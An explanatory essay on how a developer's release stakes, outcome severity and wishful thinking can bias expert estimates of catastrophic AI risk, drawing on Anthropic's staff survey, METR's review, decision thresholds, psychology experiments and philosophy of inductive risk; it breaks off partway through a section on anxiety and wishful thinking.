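# How Stakes and Release Decisions Bias Expert Estimates of Catastrophic AI Risk

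## Estimates, stakes and bias: the terms and how a bias can be detected

Before releasing its AI model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked sixteen of its technical staff whether better tooling could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Many yes answers would have pointed toward stronger safeguards, and the staff had reason to know it. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an outside assessment by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, says Anthropic introduced the survey as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", the company's next safety level.

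Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rest largely on expert judgment because there are no past catastrophes to count. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, observes that experts often fall back on their best guesses. These experts are seldom indifferent to the outcome. Some work for the company that wants to release the model, and others have spent years worrying about a catastrophe. Either circumstance might shift their estimates, which a developer or a government may then act on.

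### The terms

A *probability estimate* is a number expressing how likely someone judges an event to be. The term covers both the figure a person privately believes and the figure they report, though researchers usually see only the reported one. The two can differ, as when an engineer believes 3% but writes 1% on a form that her manager will read.

*Stakes* are what someone gains or loses if the event happens, or if the estimate turns out wrong. For a developer's employee, they include the catastrophe itself and the more mundane consequences of a false alarm, such as a delayed product. *Decision pressure* is the influence that a pending decision has on an estimate that will help settle it. Anthropic's staff survey was clearly open to this pressure, since the company ran it mainly to inform its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to determine whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

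*Bias* is a one-directional shift in estimates that the evidence about the event does not justify. Pressure alone is not bias, because a person under heavy pressure may still answer as the evidence warrants. A startling estimate is not necessarily biased either, because it may be right.

Ordinary mistakes are different again. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI systems would help attackers. One expert apparently ignored the baseline figure and gave a number three times lower. Another gave identical answers for every benchmark task linked to a given risk factor, however hard the task. Slips like these have no common direction, so over many experts they tend to cancel. Bias does not cancel. Write the answer of person *i* as

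x_i = q + b + e_i

where q is the probability that the evidence supports, b is a shift that the whole group shares, and e_i is that person's own error, which averages zero across people. If the errors are independent, averaging over n people shrinks their contribution in proportion to 1/√n and leaves b exactly as it was.

A large survey can therefore give a precise estimate that is wrong. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The standard error of that mean is 23/√1,321, or about 0.6 points. If every answer included the same unjustified shift of five points, the mean would be five points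 off, but the standard error would still be 0.6.

The middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70%. Bias could produce a spread that wide, but so could honest disagreement, because careful people weigh thin evidence differently and q itself varies from person to person. CSET illustrates the problem with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because you know one side has a star, and at most 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. Asked for a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. CSET attributes the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 to ignorance. Answers of 1/4 and 1/2 are both consistent with the sides you have seen. This is a problem for estimates of AI risk, because a motive can move an estimate a long way within such a gap without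 contradicting the evidence.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% probability, about 10% of them happen. Only a series of forecasts can be calibrated. An *expert* is someone consulted for their knowledge of the subject, such as an AI researcher, a specialist in AI risk or an employee who has worked with the model. That knowledge does not guarantee a record of good forecasts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered judgments from 272 experts. It relied on specialists because telling 24 kinds of risk apart takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack, but it warns that the specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated than those forecasters' would be.

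### How an estimate should enter a decision

Suppose a developer must either release a model or hold it back. Release brings a benefit B. With probability p it also leads to a catastrophe that costs L. The expected gain from release is then B − pL, and release makes sense if pL is below B. Dividing by L gives a threshold for the probability:

p* = B/L

Let B be 1 and L be 1,000, in the same unit, so p* is 0.1%. At an estimate of 0.05%, the expected loss is 0.5, which is 0.5 less than the benefit, so the developer should release the model. At 0.2%, the expected loss is 2, which is 1 more than the benefit, so the developer should hold the model back. Both estimates round to 0% and most people would call either one negligible, but they lead to opposite decisions.

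What matters is where a shift falls. Moving from 30% to 30.15% is as large a step in percentage points as moving from 0.05% to 0.2%, and in this example it changes nothing, because both numbers lie far above the threshold. The worse the catastrophe, the finer the distinctions on which the decision turns: with L at 1,000,000, p* is one in a million. Few people have any practice in telling such probabilities apart. Coarse answer scales make it harder still. METR objected that the lowest answer on the crucial question in Anthropic's survey was "<50% chance", which leaves open everything from 0% to 50%, and it proposed an option below 1%. (That question concerned an ability and not a catastrophe, so p* does not apply to it directly.)

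The formula simplifies a good deal. It takes the benefit as certain and treats a loss of 1,000 as exactly a thousand times as bad as a loss of 1. The value used for p should be only the probability of catastrophe that this release adds, beyond what other developers' models would cause anyway. Anyone who thinks no number can express the loss from human extinction will not assign a value to L.

The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. If the developer collects all of B but would bear only a tenth of L, its private threshold is 1%, ten times the threshold for society. Such a developer could favor release at an estimated risk of 0.2% without biasing the estimate. Disagreement about a release is therefore weak evidence that anyone's probability is biased, since the parties may agree on p and differ over B and L.

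### Where the estimates are used

An explicit p* can be hard to find in developers' policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 0% for expressing its risk tolerance as a quantified probability times a quantified severity. The framework describes severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it attaches no probability to any specific risk.

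Developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability, set in a safety policy, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these as the most common approach in developers' frameworks and treats capability as a proxy for risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit risk directly, as p* does. They judged risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then making decisions mainly by capability.

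Tests do not always settle whether a model has reached the threshold, so someone must still make a judgment. Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that they could no longer rule the threshold out, and the company based its determination primarily on the staff survey. The result also depends on how the threshold is worded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold can therefore result from a low estimate or a high threshold, and anyone looking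 for bias in the estimate must also check how the threshold was set.

Developers publish these judgments in two kinds of document. A *system card* reports a model's test results and the developer's risk judgments at release. A *risk report* is published periodically and gives the developer's argument for how high the catastrophic risk from its models is, given its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a risk report every three to six months. Each must contain a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the benefits justify the risks. This is the company's nearest equivalent to comparing pL with B. The company's own specialists draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and also decide on deployment.

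Anthropic states its verdicts in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk of sabotage by AI models "very low but not negligible", and concluded that the company's development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its rating for misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". An outsider cannot tell which side of the release threshold either rating falls on without figures for p, B and L. In the worked example, 0.05% and 0.2% could both be called "very low".

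These documents also have influence outside the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Policymakers who want a view from outside the developers can turn to expert surveys such as that of Grace and colleagues. The respondents do not make decisions about any particular release, but they may still care a great deal about the answer.

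### Three tests for bias

Forecasts are usually checked against what happens. This is impossible for a catastrophe that has never happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check. An investigator also cannot compare an expert's estimate with the correct q, because nobody knows q. The investigator can instead change something that should not affect the estimate and see whether it does, or look at the same experts' estimates of events whose outcomes can be observed.

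**Equivalent questions.** An investigator can ask for the same probability in two logically equivalent forms. Someone who gives a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century should give a 90% chance that it does not. If people asked the negative form say 80%, the group's answers are inconsistent, which the investigator can establish without knowing anything about AI. This shows that the wording changed the answers. It does not show which answer better fits the evidence, and it does not by itself reveal a motive, since careless reading would produce the same result.

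The method also requires the two versions of a question to be truly equivalent, which is easy to get wrong. CSET's three questions about the die sound interchangeable but have three different correct answers. The investigator also has to ask both versions. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's framing nudged the staff toward low answers, because the crucial question sat under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR may well be right, but a survey with one wording can't measure that effect. Showing a neutral heading to a randomly chosen half of the staff would have given at least a rough idea of its size.

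**Randomly assigned roles or stakes.** This test gives the most direct evidence of cause. Researchers give all participants the same evidence and randomly assign either their role (advising the developer or the regulator) or the stakes they read about (an accident that would kill ten people or ten million). Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in what they were assigned. If the gap between their average estimates is too large to be due to chance, the role or the stakes must have caused it.

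Comparing existing groups cannot replace random assignment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard an adapted version of Grace and colleagues' question and got a mean of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers Grace and colleagues had surveyed. Part of the gap could have arisen because the audience selected itself, the question included an extra phrase, respondents answered in ranges, or AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. The comparison therefore cannot establish whether worried people overestimate the risk.

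Random assignment also has limits. If participants assigned to be developers say 2% and those assigned to be regulators say 6%, at least one group has moved away from the evidence, but the gap alone isn't enough to tell which. A control group with no role helps, though its estimate need not be right either. An experimenter who varies severity must also make sure that severity carries no information about frequency. Very large earthquakes are rarer than small ones, for example, and a participant who reasons that way is not biased. Finally, a volunteer who plays an employee for twenty minutes has no salary, shares or colleagues at risk, and she did not choose her employer because she already believed its products were safe. An effect in the experiment therefore shows that roles can move estimates, but the effect inside a company could be larger or smaller.

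**Outcomes of related events.** Experts who estimate the chance of catastrophe can also estimate things whose outcomes will become known, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by June or how much time an AI tool will save. If their estimates repeatedly miss in the same direction, they are biased, and the investigator can measure the bias against the actual outcomes, which the other tests don't allow. METR applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's survey. It doubted that people are calibrated when they answer surveys about AI's effect on their own work, because of its experience running randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity.

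A bias found on related questions, such as those about productivity, may not carry over to questions about catastrophe, which concern rarer and more frightening events and may affect a release decision. Observed frequencies are also little help in checking very small probabilities. In 2,000 cases, an event with a probability of 0.05% happens once on average and one with a probability of 0.2% happens four times, but nobody has 2,000 comparable releases to count. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore not enough to establish that an estimate near p* is accurate. A bad record is a reason to distrust the estimate, but it doesn't measure how far off the estimate is.

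### Two opposed predictions

The release formula represents severity as L and the gains from release as B. Neither should affect p, except where it carries information about how often the event happens. The worry is that both affect p anyway, in opposite directions.

One prediction is a *severity effect*, the tendency to judge or report an outcome as more likely because it would be worse. With the earlier figures, if the evidence supports an estimate of 0.08%, the developer should release the model. An expert who doubles that estimate because the outcome is so terrible counts L twice, once in the estimate and again in the release decision. The reported estimate is then 0.16%, and the developer holds back a model that it should have released.

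The other prediction is that an interest in release lowers estimates. Suppose the evidence supports 0.2%, but staff who want the product released, or whose employer does, come to believe or report 0.05%. The developer then accepts an expected loss twice as large as the benefit. This time B is counted twice, once in lowering the estimate and again when the developer weighs the benefit against the expected loss.

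Both effects can act on the same person. A safety researcher who holds shares in her company fears a catastrophe but profits from the release, and if the two effects cancel out, her estimate will look unbiased. An experiment therefore has to vary the severity of the catastrophe and the expert's interest in the release separately, while holding the evidence fixed.

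## How severe outcomes raise an estimate, and whether they should

Psychologists who varied how bad an outcome was while holding the evidence fixed found that people judged worse outcomes more likely under some conditions but not others. The pattern suggests that people who overstate grave risks are often being careful rather than foolish. It is harder to say whether they should express that care in a probability estimate.

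### A reason to overstate

Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, considers someone who must give a single number for a quantity she is unsure of. An error in one direction is often more harmful than an equal error in the other, which is called *asymmetric loss*. For example, if a doctor mentions a slight chance of skin cancer, a patient who reads too little into the phrase may skip the checks that would have saved her life. If she reads too much into it, she has some unnecessary monitoring and is then relieved. Weber argues that people are sensitive to this difference and shade their estimates toward the less harmful mistake. She sees this as a response to their circumstances, not an error of perception or reasoning.

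Weber's example shows the same effect in prices. A mechanic values an old Volvo at $2,300, and an uncle who likes to fix cars values it at $1,800. Giving the mechanic's figure a weight of 0.7 and the uncle's 0.3 yields $2,150. With the same evidence and the same view of the mechanic, a buyer worried about paying too much might settle on $2,025, while a seller worried about asking too little might settle on $2,275.

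Weber suggests that people start from a best guess and then imagine other values the quantity might have. If the outcome is terrible, they imagine more values above the guess than below it, which raises their estimate. By her account, severity should make no difference if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, and estimates should fall if a false alarm is worse. This last case could easily arise at an AI company, where a false alarm delays a product this month and a miss may never be discovered.

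### How large the correction should be

The best size for such a correction follows from a short calculation. An expert has to report one number, r, for the probability of a catastrophe. Let θ be the probability she would settle on if she had much better evidence. Every unit by which r falls short of θ costs a, and every unit by which it exceeds θ costs b. Her expected cost is

C(r) = a·E[max(θ − r, 0)] + b·E[max(r − θ, 0)]

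Now let her raise r by a tiny amount d. Write F(r) for the probability she gives to θ being no higher than r. With probability 1 − F(r), θ lies above her report and the change saves her a·d. With probability F(r) it lies below, and the change costs her b·d. She should keep raising r as long as a(1 − F(r)) is larger than bF(r), and stop when the two are equal, which happens at

F(r) = a/(a + b)

Her best report is the a/(a + b) quantile of her probability distribution for the risk. When a and b are equal, that is the median. When a = 9 and b = 1, it is the 90th percentile. If her median is 0.1% and her 90th percentile is 1%, she reports 1%, ten times her median, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

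The size of the correction depends on her uncertainty as much as on the losses she assigns to each kind of error. If her 90th percentile had been 0.12%, the same 9-to-1 loss ratio would have moved her report only to 0.12%. Experts on AI catastrophe are rarely that certain, so asymmetric losses can move their estimates a lot. If her original uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 99-to-1 loss ratio would lead her to report about 6.5%, which reflects her view of the losses at least as much as her view of how likely the catastrophe is.

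Only part of the rise from 0.1% to 1% is caution, though. A decision that needs a single probability should use the mean of her distribution for θ, not the median, because the small chance that θ is high adds a lot to the overall chance of the event. On the same bell curve, the mean is about 0.5%, so the safety margin is only the step from 0.5% to 1%. A critic who compared her report with her median would greatly overstate her bias.

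### Poisoned orchards and falling bombs

Severe events are usually rare, and people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events of any kind, which makes it harder to test whether severity itself raises estimates. Radiographers, for example, have overestimated the probability that a lesion was a malignant tumour, but the severity or the rarity of such tumours could explain the error.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided the problem by showing participants the true probability as a grid of coloured cells. Each of the 2,236 cells stood for a tree in an apple orchard. Grey trees bore good apples and yellow trees bore bad ones. One group read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit there. The other group read only that the bad apples were sour. Everyone estimated the chance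 that the daughter, picking at random, would take a bad apple. There were too many cells to count quickly, but both groups saw the same three grids, in which less than 5%, half, or more than 90% of the cells were yellow. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), gives the fullest account of the experiments and adds two in which severity had no effect.

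The group that read about poison gave higher estimates for all three grids. Harris and his colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants, then again with new colours, new proportions and more closely matched stories, and found a small effect each time. The test statistics imply average gaps of roughly five, three and three percentage points in the three experiments, and severity explained 9%, then 4%, then 2% of the variance.

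A different story produced no effect. In it, a pilot short of fuel has to drop a bomb somewhere inside a circle on a map. A river runs through the circle, and the bomb will not explode if it lands there. One group read that the dry land was a densely populated city, and the other read that it was empty fields. The two groups gave practically the same estimates of the chance of hitting land, even when Harris laid a grid over the map to make it look more like the orchard.

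He proposed that the two stories differ in whether anyone can still do something. The farmer can keep his daughter out of the orchard, so an underestimate could lead to her death. The pilot's bomb will fall whatever anyone thinks of the odds, so neither an overestimate nor an underestimate does any harm, and there is no asymmetric loss. To test this, he gave everyone the poison story and varied the farmer's options. In one version, the farmer had tried everything and had no feasible options left. In the other, the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of harming the girl, and had asked the participant for an estimate to help him decide. Participants advising on the fence gave estimates about three points higher on average, although the difference disappeared for the grid in which nearly every tree was poisonous.

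| Story | Participants analysed | What differed between groups | Variance explained (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | poisonous or sour apples | 0.09 |
| Orchard, repeated | 100 | poisonous or sour apples | 0.04 |
| Orchard, revised | 227 | poisonous or sour apples | 0.02 |
| Bomber | 61 | city or empty fields | 0.001, not significant |
| Bomber with grid | 110 | city or empty fields | 0.004, not significant |
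| Orchard, all poisonous | 192 | father can or cannot act | 0.03 |
| Debris from training flights | 205 | town or wasteland; site open to choice or not | 0.02 for each |

The last experiment in the table varied both severity and control. Falling debris from air force training flights would hit either a town or wasteland, and the air force either could still choose another site or had no other air space. As Harris had predicted, severity raised estimates only when the air force could still choose another site. But the standard test of whether the severity effect differed between those two conditions was not significant. The evidence that the effect depends on control is therefore good but not conclusive, because it comes from comparisons planned in advance and a test of the overall pattern.

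Harris's result counts against the most obvious rival explanation, that frightening outcomes simply feel more likely. Fear usually goes with helplessness, so an effect caused by fear should have been strongest for the father who could do nothing, but Harris found the reverse.

An expert whom a company consults before releasing a model is in much the same position as the fence adviser, because someone can still act and has asked for an estimate to decide what to do. The fence experiment changed both conditions at once, so we can't tell which one raised the estimates. The distinction matters for surveys, where a researcher answering a general question about human extinction may think the outcome is avoidable without believing that anyone will act on her answer.

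The participants were internet volunteers, not AI experts, and spent about three minutes on a made-up story. The answer scale moved in steps of five percentage points, which is far too coarse for the small probabilities that might decide a release. Even the people who read about sour apples put the chance at 13%, on average, when fewer than 5% of the trees were bad. The experiments show the direction of severity's effect and when it occurs, but they can't be used to estimate its size near a release threshold.

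They also leave open whether severity changes what people believe or only what they report. Harris thinks it probably changes belief, though mostly on indirect evidence. In a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese, buyers and sellers of a used truck privately estimated the other side's price limit, and their estimates were skewed in their own favour even though the other side would never see them. When the two sides disclosed their limits, several participants concluded that the other person was lying. If a margin for caution becomes part of what experts believe in the same way, asking them to be candid will not remove it.

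### Words and weather warnings

Readers of a verbal rating such as Anthropic's "very low" have to turn the words back into a rough number, and severity also affects that step. Weber and Hilton found that most people read "slight chance" as a higher number for stomach trouble than for skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either one gave skin cancer the higher number. Later experiments kept the event the same and changed only its consequences. Participants who read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the rise would submerge an island than when high cliffs protected it.

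Control may matter here too. Harris reports that Weber and Hilton found a reliable effect only in one set of four medical scenarios. In the severe case in that set, life-threatening side effects of a flu shot, the patient still had a choice to make.

The effect also appears in the reverse task, when weather professionals turn numbers into categories. Psychologists working with weather agencies in Southeast Asia gave forecasters the numerical likelihood of a consequence of heavy rain, such as 10–30%, and asked them to place a warning on a grid with separate scales for likelihood and severity. The forecasters could therefore mark an event as severe without changing its likelihood category. In the main study, with 213 participants, they still chose higher likelihood categories for severe events than for minor ones with the same stated probability (partial η² of 0.17).

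The effect was significant in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines, whereas a pilot study with 150 participants had found it in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. Some of the effect may also not be bias, since severe floods are rare and people might reasonably call a 40% chance of a rare event "likely".

The same people also gave higher percentages for severe events when they converted finished warnings into numbers (partial η² of 0.35), which is harder to explain away. Many of them had raised the likelihood category when sending warnings, but as receivers they made no allowance for other senders doing the same. Few seem to have realized they were raising it. When the researchers showed the two strategies side by side, between 17% and 32% of participants in each country chose the one that raises likelihood with severity. These forecasters have no special knowledge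 of AI, but unlike the orchard volunteers, they issue warnings for a living.

### Should scientists weigh the cost of being wrong?

People who adjust their estimates because some errors are worse than others may be right to do so. Philosophers of science have debated a closely related idea since the middle of the last century under the name *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The classic statement is Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953).

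1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgments is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner points out that we demand far more confidence before declaring a drug free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before declaring a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles free of defects. He also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form. AI developers likewise face the question of how probable safety must be before they release a system.

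Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free from live virus. The hypothesis is the same whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, but a probability high enough for the monkeys may be too low for the children. A scientist who "accepts" the hypothesis therefore sets one standard of proof for every possible use, and no single standard suits them all. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should assign probabilities and leave the choice of action to whoever has to act. He presents this as the position the argument leads to, without claiming that it is fully satisfactory.

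Rudner anticipated the reply. He says that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, so his argument applies to that hypothesis too.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that scientists can't avoid this problem by merely reporting their uncertainty, because an estimate of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and someone has to judge whether it is reliable enough to use. She adds that uncertainty can be hard to quantify in practice. For example, epidemiologists often take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, but nobody knows the error rate well enough to account for it in the analysis.

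Douglas's strongest example concerns a judgment scientists make before they have any probability to report. In a 1978 study, researchers fed rats dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many of the rats had cancer. Calling a doubtful slide clean risks weak regulation and calling it cancerous risks needless regulation, so Douglas thinks the pathologist can't avoid choosing which error to guard against. Industry sponsored one of the re-examinations, whose results helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

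### The argument applied to an AI risk estimate

Suppose an evaluator must estimate the probability that releasing a model will lead to a disastrous cyberattack within a year. She runs a crucial step of such an attack 40 times in a test environment. The model clearly succeeds 6 times and clearly fails 26 times. In the other 8 runs, it gets most of the way and then stops, or succeeds after a hint that may have given too much away. The success rate is 15% if she counts those 8 runs as failures and 35% if she counts them as successes. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that a capable group will try such an attack with the model, and uses the success rate as the chance that the attack succeeds, her estimate is either 0.15% or 0.35%. If the release threshold is 0.2%, the way she counts the 8 unclear runs determines whether her estimate is above or below it.

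Douglas is right that the evaluator has to decide how to count the eight runs, and that if she always resolves doubt in the direction of danger, severity has affected her estimate before she writes down a probability. Jeffrey's followers have a decent answer to this. She can give each doubtful run a 50% chance of being a real success, which yields a rate of 25% and an estimate of 0.25%, and publish the other two figures beside it. That works for eight transcripts, but a real evaluation involves dozens of these choices, such as which tasks to include, how hard to push the model and how well success in a test predicts success against a defended network, and nobody will publish the estimate for every combination.

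Rudner's regress has less force against an expert's private belief than against a published number. Someone can be 0.5% confident of a catastrophe without accepting any further hypothesis about her own confidence. But before the figure is published in a risk report, somebody has to decide that the analysis behind it is good enough, and other people will then rely on it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, on the pragmatic ground that they must communicate their results in particular forms. Answer boxes and risk ratings are two such forms. An adviser who puts the risk at 0.5% but can choose only "negligible" or "low" has to consider which label would do more harm if it were wrong.

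Inductive risk gives experts a reason to take more care over doubtful evidence and to say how they resolved the doubts. It does not by itself justify working out a probability and then raising it because the outcome is severe. To justify that, they would also need a reason to think that the person receiving the estimate will not take the severity into account.

### Counting caution twice

The recipient usually accounts for the severity of a catastrophe through the release threshold, or is supposed to. An expert who reports a high quantile to be cautious therefore counts that severity a second time. Suppose the threshold is 0.7%. The expert with the wide uncertainty has a mean of 0.5%, which favours release, but if she reports her cautious 1%, the developer holds the model back. Reporting twice her mean has the same effect as halving the threshold to 0.35% without telling anyone.

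Margins like this multiply when several people add them. Say the expert doubles her figure, a reviewer doubles it again to be safe, and whoever wrote the policy has already halved the threshold for the same reason. The company then behaves as though the risk were eight times what the evidence supports. Each person could defend their own step, but none of them can see the combined effect. The weather forecasters who raised likelihoods in the warnings they sent, and then failed to discount the likelihoods in the warnings they received, made a two-step version of this mistake.

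Hidden caution also causes people to misread estimates that contain none. A manager who suspects that the safety team doubles its risk estimates will start halving them, including those from a colleague who reported exactly what she believed. The manager will then think the risk is half as high as she believes it is.

A cautious report makes sense in one situation, when the manager treats any probability below 1% as zero, however bad the outcome. An expert who reports 0.5% will then see her warning ignored, and rounding up may be the only way to get a precaution taken. But she would be correcting a bad decision rule with a false estimate, and a regulator or an insurer may use that estimate for a different decision, where errors have different consequences. This was Jeffrey's point about the children and the monkeys.

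### Caution in the classification

Capability thresholds offer a more open place to put it. The developer has to say whether the model has reached the threshold, so Rudner's first premise holds by the company's own rules: someone has to accept or reject a hypothesis. The cost of error belongs in that decision. If wrongly clearing a model costs a, and wrongly placing it at the higher level costs b, the developer should choose the higher level whenever its probability p satisfies ap > b(1 − p), which means

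p > b/(a + b)

With a = 9 and b = 1, the cutoff is 10%. A developer who thinks there is a 20% chance the model has the dangerous ability should treat it as though it did, while still believing that it probably does not. The estimate stays at 20%, and all the caution is in the cutoff, where others can see and debate it.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has done something like this. It has designated models "High" in capability as a precaution, which doesn't mean that tests had shown them to be High or that OpenAI was confident they were. In August 2026 it said that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability, a more dangerous level, in its model GPT-6 Astra. Neither statement requires anyone to inflate a probability.

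Like Anthropic's verbal ratings, the wording leaves out the numbers. A company can say it cannot rule out a Critical ability whether it puts the chance at 2% or 40%. A precautionary label also doesn't prove that the evidence behind it is free of caution. If the testers have already scored every doubtful run as a success and the company then applies a 10% cutoff, the result accounts for the same concern twice.

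## How wanting an outcome changes its estimated probability

An evaluator who hopes her company's model will ship might resolve those doubtful test runs the other way, counting all eight as failures and reporting a risk of 0.15% when 0.25% would have been the better estimate. *Wishful thinking*, or desirability bias, means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. It would lead someone who badly wants to avoid a catastrophe to underestimate its probability, which is the opposite of the severity effect.

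People often expect the outcome they want, but it is much harder to show that wanting it causes them to expect it. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) point out that some voters may have come to prefer the candidate they already expected to win, or that the same news may have shaped both their preferences and their expectations. They therefore reviewed only experiments that manipulated what people wanted.

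They also left out outcomes that participants could influence. A runner who wants to win a race trains harder, so wanting to win improves her chances. Similarly, staff who dread a catastrophe may build better safeguards, and if they lower their estimate for that reason, the estimate isn't biased.

### Belief, report and search

Wanting an outcome can change what an evaluator believes, or only what she reports. It can also change which evidence she looks for, even if she judges every result fairly.

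Krizan and Windschitl describe an experiment in which Ditto and Lopez demonstrated biased checking. Participants took a test for a made-up enzyme deficiency. Compared with participants who thought the deficiency was harmless, those who thought it was bad for them took longer to accept that the test had finished, were more likely to repeat it and considered it less accurate.

This habit can distort an estimate without anyone misreading a result. Suppose a test for a dangerous ability is wrong 20% of the time, for dangerous and safe models alike, and 10% of models have the ability. The evaluator accepts every pass immediately. After an alarm, she runs the test again and goes by the second result. If the errors are independent, a dangerous model now passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and a safe one with probability 0.96. The probability that a model that passed is dangerous is

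(0.1 × 0.36) / (0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.96) = 4%

Someone who assumes that the model passed a single test will calculate 2.7%. The evaluator has been honest, so asking her to be honest wouldn't help. She would have to rerun tests that the model passes as readily as tests that raise an alarm, or at least record every run.

### Guesses move more than probabilities

Much of the older evidence comes from card games. In 1951, Marks asked children who knew the share of picture cards in a pack whether they expected to draw one. When 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half the children expected one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. Irwin repeated the game with students and found a much smaller gap, 61% against 48% across all the packs.

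Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 adult samples, totaling 841 people, and found that participants predicted a card more often when it was welcome, with an odds ratio of 2.26. If half the participants would predict a card when it was unwelcome, that ratio implies that 69% would predict it when it was welcome. But the effect vanished when experimenters asked for a probability or a confidence rating instead of a prediction, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations across nine samples.

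The likely reason is that a player who knows that half the cards are pictures also knows that the probability of a picture is 50%, but still has to guess what the next card will be. In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) report five experiments that support what they call biased guessing, in which people who have to guess lean toward the outcome they want. The card games may therefore be weak evidence that wanting an outcome changes what people believe. But they do suggest that a wish can bias the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model has reached a capability threshold, more than it can bias a probability estimate, at least when the evidence is close to even.

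Wanting an outcome can also bias probability estimates. The card players could calculate the right answer from the pack, but nobody can do that for AI risk. In more natural contests, such as dart games and quizzes, Krizan and Windschitl found a small average effect on probabilities (0.20 standard deviations over five samples), with large differences between experiments. When Price assigned people to dart teams and asked them for the chance that one player would beat another, they favored their own side by 3 to 10 percentage points. In a trivia contest, however, participants overestimated their teammates' chances in easy categories and underestimated them in hard ones, apparently because caring about the teammate made them focus on the teammate's strengths and weaknesses and neglect the opponent's.

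Krizan and Windschitl also argue that people restrain their wishful thinking when they expect events to prove them right or wrong. The result of a dart game is known within minutes, but a forecaster who puts the catastrophe risk of a release at 0.05% instead of 0.2% will almost certainly never find out which was closer. Laboratory results could well understate how much wanting an outcome changes estimates like hers.

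### When the bad outcome is a threat

Most of these experiments offered people something to win, but Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, threatened participants with something unpleasant. In their first experiment, a striped patch appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and participants had to decide whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of those directions, the participant had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. Participants' answers did not affect whether they were shocked, and the researchers paid them for accuracy, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

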